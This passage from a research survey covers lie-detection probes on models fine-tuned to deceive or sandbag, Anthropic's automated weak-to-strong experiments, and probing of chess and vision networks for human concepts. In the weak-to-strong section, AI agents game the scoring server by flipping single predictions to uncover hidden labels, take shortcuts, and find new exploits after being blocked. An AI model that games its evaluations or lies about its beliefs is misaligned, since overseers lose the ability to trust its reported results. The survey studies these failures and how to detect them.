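A model trained to lie may be harder to catch than one instructed to lie. To test this, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to keep secrets. One believed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. For some secrets, including this one, they also checked that the belief affected answers to new kinds of questions.

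The probes did much worse on these models. One based on earlier work fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52. The researchers' own probe, which reads the activations when the model answers a question about whether it lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Badly placed thresholds were part of the problem, since both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret. They tested trained lies at only one model size, so the rising trend they found applies only to prompted lies.

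In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported better results in *Telling FIBS*. Their team overlaps with the one that ran the labelling experiments. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations in which most of the lies contradicted something said earlier, so a reader could spot them without knowing anything about the model. They then tested the probes on lies that a reader could not identify from the conversation alone.

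In one test, a model answered an exam question the same way ten times. The researchers then told it that the answer key gave a different answer, and kept only the replies that argued for the new answer without mentioning the key. A follow-up question asked whether the model would have given the new answer without the key, and the researchers scored how the probes responded to the answer "Yes". The most elaborate probe, a small neural network that reads several layers at once, scored close to the maximum on Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, but did worse at 2 billion.

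Another test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. With a follow-up question, AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, depending on the probe, and at least 0.98 on every larger Qwen model, up to 397 billion parameters. A Claude model labeled the answers, and the researchers used only those it judged clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, leaving out more than 80%. In both tests, scores improved greatly from the smallest model to the next size up. Beyond that, they were too close to the maximum to show whether detection kept getting easier.

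The probes also transferred to lies that models had been trained to tell. On the seven kinds of secret-keeping model from the earlier study, the median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the earlier team's best probe. However, the teams used different questions and examples of honesty, and the newer probe's input included the written reasoning that revealed the secret. When the newer team removed this reasoning and added a follow-up question, the median was 0.91 across these seven kinds of model and an eighth that the team had trained. The model's own probabilities of answering yes or no to "Did you respond truthfully?" also gave a median of 0.91. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies.

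The probe did worst on a model trained to underperform at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. When the conversation contained an example of that behaviour, the score rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues suspect that without the example, the model may not have believed that it had the hidden goal. If so, the low score came from wrong labels rather than a failure of the probe. The researchers could not easily tell which explanation was correct, even though they had chosen the goal themselves.

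These results are encouraging for concept-pointing, because probes trained on lies that a reader can spot also detected many that a reader would miss. But the hidden beliefs concerned matters that people understand, such as the user's gender or a political event. The exam test comes closest to what a superhuman model would require, since its labels came from the model's own consistent answers rather than an answer key. Researchers could run the same test on questions that nobody can answer, but they would have to assume that the model's answers match its beliefs when nothing pressures it to lie. A human simulator would also answer consistently, and researchers would then mistake its predictions of human opinion for the model's beliefs.

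## Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong research of 2026

People designed the earlier weak-to-strong methods and could test only a few at a time. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents searched for methods instead. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that the agents almost closed the gap on choosing the better of two chatbot replies. That task is much like reward modelling, where OpenAI's student models had usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. But the agents could see scores computed from correct labels, which nobody will have for tasks beyond human judgement.

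### The experiment

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The test examples came partly from the same datasets as the training examples and partly from two others. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five more days. They proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and shared their findings. Each started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces, but an agent could submit predictions to a server an unlimited number of times and get back their PGR. After a combined 800 hours of work, the best PGR was 0.97.

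Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail:

| Method | What it does | PGR on chat preferences |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with an evolution strategy | Favours weak labels that match an unsupervised truth probe, then makes the student's verdicts more consistent | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Combines each weak label with the strong model's own leaning | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the weak labels that best fit how the strong model groups similar examples | 0.75 |
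| MDL curriculum | Trains first on the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels that the student learns least from | 0.62 |

Every method except the MDL curriculum uses information about the strong model to decide how much to trust a label. These methods are therefore forms of concept-pointing, and should work best when the model already clearly represents which reply is better.

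### A truth probe combined with weak labels

The method with a PGR of 0.93 builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to be consistent under negation without using labels. It has six steps:

1. Show the strong model each pair of replies in both orders, and train a CCS probe on the activations. A consistent probe prefers the same reply whichever one comes first. Train one probe per layer and keep the one with the lowest loss.
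2. Decide which end of the probe's scale means "better". The original CCS experiments used correct answers for this. Here, the method picks the reading that agrees with most of the weak labels.
3. Give each pair a weight. If the probe and the supervisor agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is a small fraction of the lower one. Draw a new training set in which pairs with higher weights appear more often.
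4. Fine-tune the strong model on this set for one pass, using the supervisor's labels.
5. Make a small random change to the student's trainable weights, and separately make the opposite change. Test both versions on 200 unlabelled training examples, and move the weights towards whichever version is more confident and consistent. Repeat with new random changes. This is the evolution strategy.
6. Do all of this 16 times from different random starting points and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

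Suppose the probe is 90% confident that reply A is better, and the supervisor is 70% confident in its choice. If the supervisor also chose A, the pair's weight is 0.9. If it chose B, and the small fraction is a tenth, the weight is 0.07, so the pair will hardly affect training.

The score in step 5 is the average over the examples of:

(1 − |p − q|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the student's probability that A is better when A comes first, and q is the same probability when A comes second. If both are 0.9, the score is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A student that always preferred the first reply would score much lower.

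Step 5 uses no labels, so it shares the weakness Farquhar and colleagues found in CCS. A student that always preferred the longer reply could be perfectly confident and consistent. The weak labels make this less likely by starting the student near the intended concept. But they could also start it near a rival concept that the supervisor had confused with the intended one. The high PGR was the agents' only way of knowing that this hadn't happened.

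### Transfer to mathematics and coding

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions to maths and programming problems, retuning only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the best result from the human-tuned methods. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding.

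Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the method that failed relied heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate on code than on maths. If nobody could have marked the code, developers who had seen this method succeed on chat and maths would have had good reason to use it on code too. Without correct labels, they could not have found out that it did harm or that the student's guesses about code were poor.

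### Shortcuts in the data

The researchers ran the main search on chat preferences because the agents had found ways to do the other two tasks without using the weak supervisor or the strong model's knowledge:

- On maths, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. One agent ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer.
- On coding, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model, then found which groups contained more correct ones.
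- Agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which showed directly whether the code worked.

Some agents exploited the scoring server instead. They changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and checked whether PGR rose or fell. With 1,000 test questions and a 20-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, for example, one more correct answer raises PGR by 0.005, which is enough to reveal the label. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random seeds, kept the one that scored best, and used it to train the next generation.

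Anthropic detected and disqualified entries that gamed the tests. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block the tricks, the agents found others.

Methods that exploited patterns in the data still scored well on harder test questions, which included recent competition problems in maths and, in coding, problems harder than those in the training set. Someone extrapolating from a PGR that holds up as questions get harder could therefore conclude that the student is applying the intended concept, when it may just be choosing the most common answer. That shortcut would probably fail on problems so hard that most attempts give the same wrong answer, and those are the problems where people would most need help.

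### Transfer to larger models

The April experiment used one supervisor and one student, so it cannot show how PGR changes with model size. The researchers did try one method, the EM posterior, on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and its data on which chat replies are more helpful. (Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report names the EM posterior.)

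EM stands for expectation-maximization, a way of improving two estimates in turn. The method first prompts the untrained strong model to pick the better of two replies, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders, and measures how strongly the model prefers one. It then estimates how reliable the weak supervisor is on each kind of example. Bayes' rule combines the two into a probability that a given reply is better. The student trains on these probabilities, and its predictions then help correct the probabilities for another round.

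For example, say the strong model puts the probability that A is better at 80%. The supervisor chooses B, and is right 60% of the time on examples like this. The combined probability of A is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

so the method overrules the supervisor. If the strong model had put A at only 52%, the result would be about 42%, and the method would still favour the supervisor's answer.

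With Sonnet 4, the best configuration improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's leanings on the production data were too weak to correct many labels, as in the 52% case. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that the problem was poor elicitation of the model's knowledge rather than a fundamental limit of the method. They measured its leaning only from the single token with which it answered A or B, and did not let it reason first or try scoring longer continuations.

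Their explanation is plausible, since Sonnet 4 is unlikely to know less about good replies than a model with 4 billion parameters. If it is correct, there is still a problem for extrapolation, because a way of reading the model's judgement that worked on the small model failed on the large one, even though the large one had the knowledge. The trial changed the data as well as the model, so it can't show whether size caused the failure.

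A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), had more success with larger models. Agents looked for training methods that reduce ten known problems, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. They developed them on open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers then used one method per problem to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements carried over for all ten problems.

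The researchers measured this on benchmarks the agents had never seen, but they had also used those benchmarks to choose among the leading methods. A simulated audit, in which another model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, was a cleaner test because they had not used it to choose the methods. The trained larger models did at least as well on the audit as the untrained ones.

The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* lists ten transfers between models. Four crossed model families, such as one from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to a 14-billion-parameter Phi model, so the methods did not depend on quirks of a single family. But six of the larger models were at most twice the size of the smaller ones, while OpenAI had earlier considered gaps of up to four orders of magnitude in effective compute.

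The follow-up also had no weak supervisor. Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks already measure, which they contrasted with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge. Their results are evidence that a training method can still work on a modestly larger model when people can check the behaviour it is meant to produce.

In another part of the follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions on Opus 4.8 itself and could see how each one scored, so this was not a test of transfer.

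### Choosing methods without correct labels

Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result. If 100 methods all had a true PGR of 0.80, and random error in each measurement had a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest measured PGR would be about 0.93 on average. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited submissions, "our test set is a validation set", meaning that it guided the search as well as measuring the outcome. The 0.94 on maths is reassuring because the agents had not developed the method on that dataset, although retuning the method's settings may have used correct labels again.

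A fresh test set can correct an inflated score, but correct labels were also used to select the methods. If some methods taught the student to prefer good replies and others to prefer long or confident ones, a few submissions could be enough to distinguish them by their scores. The researchers found that limiting submissions suppressed the agents' tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

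OpenAI's researchers had also checked their methods against correct labels, but Anthropic's agents relied on such labels far more, because every score the agents received was computed from them.

Anthropic hopes to find methods on tasks that people can grade and then use them on tasks that are harder to judge, such as evaluating research plans. This only works if methods that do well on the first kind of task also do well on the second. The failure on coding shows that a method can fail to transfer even between tasks with known answers. The best method may also depend on model size. Approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in a prompt mostly failed on the small models, so a search on those models would discard them, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues think they might work on more capable models.

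*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that humans systematically misjudge. The paper points out that nobody can directly evaluate how an agent trained on easier tasks performs on these harder ones, so researchers would have to predict how its training will generalise. The April experiment gave researchers little practice at such predictions because they could always measure the outcome.

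Developers could replace the missing correct labels with human judgements, but this might make matters worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when training rewards human approval, the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. A search scored on human labels would similarly favour methods that produce human simulators. The more methods the agents tried, the more likely they would be to find such a method, and it would score highest.

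## Human concepts in chess networks stronger than people

Most of the experiments so far tested models trained on human text, using questions that people could answer. Chess avoids both limitations. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so pretraining leakage cannot explain any human concepts inside it. With search, it plays better than any person. Ordinary programs can compute many human chess concepts for any position, so researchers still have correct labels when the player they are studying is superhuman.

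Chess engines are now far stronger than people. According to *PAWN* (2026), a paper on the value of chess pieces, the original version of the engine Stockfish had an Elo rating of 2747, while Stockfish 18 is rated 3692. A player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for each point the opponent scores. At those ratings, the original should win none of 100 games against Stockfish 18.

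AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability and predicts the result of the game. The search uses these estimates to explore continuations and choose a move. The network trains on the search's choices and the results of the games, and the improved network then guides the search in the next games.

### Reading human concepts from AlphaZero

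McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes for chess concepts on all 20 layers of the network's main body, at many points over a million training steps. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine whose developers had written human chess knowledge into formulas for things like king safety and piece mobility. Stockfish 8 combines these into a total score that measures which side stands better. The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves, most of them simpler, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

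Each layer produces 16,384 activations, so an unrestricted probe could learn a good deal that the network does not represent. The researchers therefore used sparse probes, which can rely on only a few activations. For concepts with a numerical value, training minimises:

average squared error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| + |b|)

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer weights in use.

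They scored these probes by r², the share of the variation in a concept that the probe predicts:

r² = 1 − (probe's squared error / squared error of always guessing the average)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 4 and the probe's error is 1, r² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1.

Early in training, probes could hardly predict Stockfish's total score. Their accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps on, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. Probes for many other concepts improved from about 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results. Probes also predicted many concepts better from the network's layers than from the raw board, so the network had partly computed those concepts.

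The network's evaluations also came to resemble human ones. McGrath and colleagues predicted its estimate of who would win from the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weight on each type of piece in this prediction was close to the value that beginners learn for it.

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the probing on 12 training checkpoints of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. They tested eight human concepts and one set of random labels. Their results closely resembled those from AlphaZero, so the finding does not depend on one company's private network.

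An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained, and some of the errors followed a pattern. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe was furthest from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the probe overrated White's position, White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish handles such exchanges in its search, so its formula can ignore them, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them. The probe may therefore have found AlphaZero's own evaluation, which matches the human-designed one in most positions but differs in ones like these. Researchers could detect this difference because a program could compute the intended score. A similar difference might go unnoticed for a concept that people could label only in easy cases.

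These results also concern the network alone, while the superhuman player is the network combined with search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) let a more recent Leela network play on Lichess without search. Its ratings ranged from 2099 to 2306 depending on the time limit, which is strong but well below the best people. Some of what makes AlphaZero superhuman may therefore come from search and never appear in the activations that researchers probe.

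In the game of Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested an AlphaZero-style Hex program, which combines a neural network with search, on patterns that people teach to new players. During training, the program as a whole began to use these patterns before probes became more accurate at detecting them in its network. Apparently the search found the patterns first, and the network learned them later as it was trained to predict the search's choices.

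### Concepts that people lack

Probes like these find only concepts that people have already defined. A later experiment looked for concepts that AlphaZero had but people did not. The experimenters searched for directions in the network's activations that gave higher scores to lines of play AlphaZero's search had favoured than to lines it had rejected, and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

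They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the network on examples of it and checked whether that network chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions. They counted a concept as new if it fitted patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games.

Four top grandmasters tried to learn the remaining concepts. They solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles involving the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. With so few players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice.

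This is the reverse of concept-pointing, since the network supplied the correct answers and people had to work out the concept. The result suggests that some superhuman knowledge is close enough to human ideas for an expert to learn. It doesn't show how much, because the experimenters had already discarded any concept that a weaker network could not learn from examples. The grandmasters were also among the few people likely to learn such concepts.

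It is harder to put an engine's ideas into words. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked eight language models why Stockfish 18 preferred one move to another. Each explanation had to include rules, written as short programs, that would be true of positions reached after the best move and false of those reached after a weaker one. The researchers tested each rule on three groups of new positions:

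- eight that followed the best move and kept its advantage
- eight that followed the weaker move
- eight that began with the best move but lost the advantage through a later mistake

A rule's score was its accuracy on the group where it did worst. With ordinary prompting, the models averaged between 3% and 17%. Many of their rules described incidental details, such as which squares the queens stood on, and these details often remained true after the later mistake. The researchers' own method, which first collects ideas that are more common in winning positions than in losing ones, raised the averages to between 17% and 30%.

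These scores are very low. Guessing at random on each position would average about 35%, since the worst of three groups of eight coin-flip guesses usually has about three correct. Press and Golubev measured whether ideas sort positions correctly, not whether Stockfish uses them, so their results don't conflict with the probing studies. But they suggest that finding human concepts inside a strong player is far from enough to explain its moves.

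### Concepts that fade in later layers

Some human concepts became harder to read in the later layers of AlphaZero's network. In well-trained versions, r² for Stockfish's measures of threats, material and imbalance (how well each side's mix of pieces works together) peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. For imbalance, this drop appeared after about 100,000 training steps.

McGrath and colleagues also tested a simpler measure of material that only counts pieces. Probes could read each player's count at every layer, and the difference between the two counts became easier to read in later layers. So AlphaZero still tracked who had more pieces, even as Stockfish 8's particular way of valuing them became harder to read. The researchers suggest that later layers had either used this valuation and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

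In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from a similar pattern. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search and, unlike AlphaZero, learned from Stockfish's evaluations. They took positions from a test suite that experts had labelled with strategic themes. For six themes, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in the opponent's half), they trained probes on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18.

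In the early layers, the best probes identified the themes with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50–65%, and guessing would score 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model's thinking becomes less human as it gets better at chess.

The researchers also tested whether the probes had found general ideas or familiar arrangements of pieces. They used Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. Players rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions from Chess960 games.

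| Theme | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

The table shows results for the most accurate of the paper's three kinds of probe, trained only on standard chess. The paper's summary describes a drop of 10–20%, but across all three kinds of probe, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The probes relied partly on features of standard positions, but they still did much better than guessing on an unfamiliar form of the game, which the model plays far less well.

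### Depth and strength

Lomasov and colleagues compared early and late layers of the same network, which all contribute to the same moves, rather than a stronger player with a weaker one. A concept could also fade between layer 2 and layer 15 of a beginner-level network, in which case the fading would have nothing to do with strength.

Depth is related to strength within a single Leela network. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after a given layer, by skipping all later layers' contributions. They had these cut-off versions play one another in a tournament. The version that stopped after the first layer was rated 609, the one that stopped after the sixth was rated 993, and the full 15-layer network was rated 2268. Most of the improvement came in the last few layers.

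But in Leela, the preferences of the later layers were not less human. Sandmann and colleagues measured how much the moves favoured at each layer would change four of Stockfish 8's human-designed scores:

- the safety of the player's own king
- the vulnerability of the opponent's king
- the player's threats
- the opponent's threats

Early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves. Later layers gave increasing weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The cut-off versions became more cautious as they became stronger, a change that a chess coach could describe.

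The researchers also used these concepts to change the network's play. In some puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a safer one. When they pushed the activations at a late layer towards giving less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of a separate set of such puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of change raised its score from 88.6% to 92.4%. Pushing the activations in random directions had much less effect. So people can use a human concept to steer the network's moves in the expected way, even near the end of the network, which shows more than a correlation between the concept and information in the network.

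Research on Go also counts against a general drift away from human ideas. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) reports on probing two networks for the terms people use in game commentary. In both networks, simple board patterns were easiest to read from early layers, while the players' terms were easiest to read from later ones. Where a concept is most readable seems to depend on how soon it is useful in play. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that patterns that let a player win at once were clearest in the last layers, while patterns useful only later in the game were clearest in the middle layers.

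A better way to separate depth from strength is to change how well a single network plays. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did this with Maia-3, which, like Maia-2, takes a skill rating as an input. He removed each of its 128 attention heads (components that pass information between squares) in turn and measured how much a move's score changed. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, giving more weight to heads with larger effects.

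When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, this average shifted deeper for every type of move he measured. For knight forks, where a knight attacks the king and queen at once, it shifted by 0.88 layers out of eight. Stronger play therefore relied more on later layers. However, some heads that became more important seemed to compute ordinary human chess ideas, such as how knights move and which squares would allow a fork.

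### Probes on players of different strength

Testing the claim that stronger players are less human internally requires probing for the same concepts in players of different strength. Comparing training checkpoints comes closest to this test. AlphaZero was about 350 Elo points stronger after 64,000 steps than after 32,000, and gained roughly another 120 to 150 points by 128,000. Over the same period, many human concepts became easier to read from the network. Training continued for another 872,000 steps after the accuracy of reading Stockfish's total score had levelled off. The program presumably kept improving during those steps, but the score did not become harder to read.

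Lovering and colleagues found the same rise in Hex. Probe accuracy on the best layer increased with playing strength, and the final program was close to perfect on a 9×9 board. They also examined four finished programs of different depths and widths, but these were too similar in strength to show a trend.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) compares two fully trained networks that predict the text of chess moves. The networks have 8 and 16 layers, and neither plays at a superhuman level. The paper uses probes to identify which piece is on each square. The larger network scored higher in 9 of 13 categories, but both scored at least 0.97 out of 1 in every category, which left little room for a difference.

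| Player | What varied | How readable human concepts were |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Amount of training | Rose, then levelled off |
| Leela Chess Zero | Amount of training | Similar to AlphaZero |
| Hex program | Amount of training | Rose with playing strength |
| Chess language models | 8 or 16 layers | Close to the maximum in both |
| Maia-2, which imitates people | Skill setting | Almost no change |

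None of these comparisons shows human concepts becoming less readable as players get stronger. But most of the rise came while the networks were still learning to play well, so it does not show what happens as a player moves further beyond people. The levelling off in AlphaZero is the best evidence on that, though it comes only from positions in human games. McGrath and colleagues chose these so that they could test every checkpoint on the same set. Human concepts might be less readable in the positions that superhuman players reach against one another.

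Researchers could check this fairly easily, because the Leela project has published many networks and training checkpoints. They could train the same probes on a series of them, using positions from both human and engine games, and measure each network's playing strength separately. If accuracy at the best layer fell steadily as strength increased, that would support Lomasov and colleagues' claim. A fall confined to the last few layers would support it only if it grew with strength.

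Even then, a concept that probes can read may not be important to the engine. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) extended probing to the neural network in Stockfish. Pálsson's thesis on the same research, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta* (2024), reports that how well probes read a concept correlates only moderately with how much the concept matters to the engine.

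A network can also share people's concepts and still play differently, just as two players can both understand king safety and disagree about what to give up for it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that versions of Stockfish matched the human player's move in only 33–41% of positions.

### Concepts that winning does not require

For concept-pointing, the chess results mainly support the premise that a system that surpasses people can still represent human concepts. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but it developed representations of king safety, mobility and piece value that researchers can read from its network. People and AlphaZero probably both arrived at these concepts through playing chess because the concepts help win games.

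Networks can represent a human concept less clearly when winning does not depend on it. In Hex, an empty cell is dead if it cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. People learn not to waste moves there. The Hex program's training rewarded it only for winning, however long the game took. Probes detected dead cells and a closely related concept less accurately than other patterns, and the fully trained program still made pointless moves in about 25% of the tests. Lovering and colleagues warn that a program can play remarkably well while giving little importance to a concept people find useful.

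Many concepts that matter in alignment are more like dead cells than king safety. The rules of chess determine whether a king is in danger, but whether a program does what a user wanted depends on the user, and a model's training may not require it to represent that accurately. Training on human text and feedback is more likely than AlphaZero's training to make a model represent what people want, but also more likely to make it represent what people will approve of.

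Chess also removes the concept most easily mistaken for truth, which is what people believe. AlphaZero never had to predict what a person would say, so it had little reason to develop a separate feature for human opinion. It makes no statements either, so nobody can test whether it is honest. Programs correctly labelled even the hardest positions, so the researchers never had to rely on labels from easy cases to pick out the right concept in cases beyond human judgement.

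## Image and language models that became less like people as they improved

As AlphaZero improved, human chess concepts became easier to read from its network, until the trend levelled off. Image classifiers and language models showed a similar trend at first, becoming more like people as they improved, but beyond a certain point, better models were less like people. The researchers who measured these trends were mostly looking for good models of human vision and reading, but their results also bear on how far a rising trend can be trusted to continue.

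### Which parts of a picture matter

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and researchers often rank image classifiers by how many of its pictures they put in the right one. For years, networks that scored higher were also better models of the primate visual system. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, asked whether they recognise objects the way people do. They compared people with 84 networks using three sources of data:

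- ClickMe, a game in which a person reveals parts of a photograph until a network can name the object. Clicks from many players make a map of the parts that people find important. There were maps for 196,499 images.
- Clicktionary, a version with two human players. It has only 200 images, but the maps are more reliable.
- A speed test, in which 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture contained an animal. Each picture showed between 1% and 100% of its important pixels.

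The two games measure where people find the useful features, and the speed test measures how they use them. The researchers made a similar map for a network by calculating how strongly each pixel affected the network's output, then measured the rank correlation between this map and the human one. Maps from two random halves of the human players had a correlation of 0.66, so a network with a correlation of 0.33 would count as 50% aligned.

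DenseNet121 aligned best with the ClickMe maps, but reached only 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, was 22% aligned, the same as BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. Clicktionary gave a similar result. On the speed test, BagNet33 was the most human-like network, so the best match came at a lower accuracy than on ClickMe.

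Alignment was low even at its peak. An average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture, matched people at least as well as half of the networks did.

Higher accuracy on ImageNet also may not mean better vision. Fel and colleagues point out that some of its labels are wrong and that newer networks may exploit shortcuts in the data. If so, the networks became less like people partly because they learned the quirks of one benchmark.

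### The turning point in newer networks

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, checked the trend on hundreds of networks, many of them newer. They found a rise and then a fall on three measures:

| Measure of likeness | Where the fall began |
|---|---|
| Predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex | About 70% accuracy on ImageNet |
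| Predicting neurons while monkeys looked at different parts of a picture | TResNet, a classifier from 2020 |
| Matching the ClickMe maps | A ResNet50 trained to resist misleading images |

In the test of neurons with varied viewing positions, 111 networks (30%) were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. TResNet was not among the four, so the fall began before networks became superhuman at the task. EVA-02 (2023), which was one of the four, predicted the neurons' responses only about as well as MobileNetV3 (2019). The reversal also appeared when the researchers measured accuracy on harder versions of ImageNet, so quirks of the original test probably don't explain all of it.

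Linsley and Serre had also worked on the 2022 paper, so this result extends the earlier one but isn't an independent replication. They tested which features of the networks might explain the fall. Among the less accurate networks, those with more training data predicted neurons better, but among the more accurate ones, no feature they tested made a significant difference, including training data, number of parameters and type of architecture. Extrapolating from the less accurate networks would have suggested that more data would keep helping.

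### Training networks to look where people look

Fel and colleagues also found that networks can become more accurate and more human-like together. Their "neural harmonizer" changes what the network is trained to minimise:

loss = classification error + λ × mismatch with the human map

The constant λ sets how much the human maps count. The mismatch term compares the two maps at several resolutions, but only in the areas that matter most. The full formula also penalises large weights.

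With this training, a vision transformer went from 28.7% to 72.6% alignment on ClickMe, and its accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 became more aligned but hardly more accurate. The harmonized networks also did better on the speed test, although nothing in their training required them to use features as people do. So a network can be highly accurate without relying on different features from people, but ordinary training does not reward it for relying on the same ones.

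The researchers lacked the resources to train the largest models of the time this way, and thought such models might need more human maps. The harmonizer trains the whole network on human maps, so it is closer to teaching a concept than to pointing at one.

### Surprisal and reading time

People tend to spend longer on a word they did not expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

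surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. A language model supplies the probabilities. To test how well they match readers' expectations, researchers first predict the reading time of each word from simple facts about it, then add surprisal:

reading time = a + b × length + c × position in sentence + d × surprisal

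They choose the a, b, c and d that best fit the data. The more the fit improves when they add surprisal, the better the model's predictions match readers' expectations.

Training a language model lowers its average surprisal, so better models assign higher probability to ordinary text. In 2018, Goodkind and Bicknell found that models' fit to human reading times improved linearly as the models got better, and other researchers confirmed the general trend.

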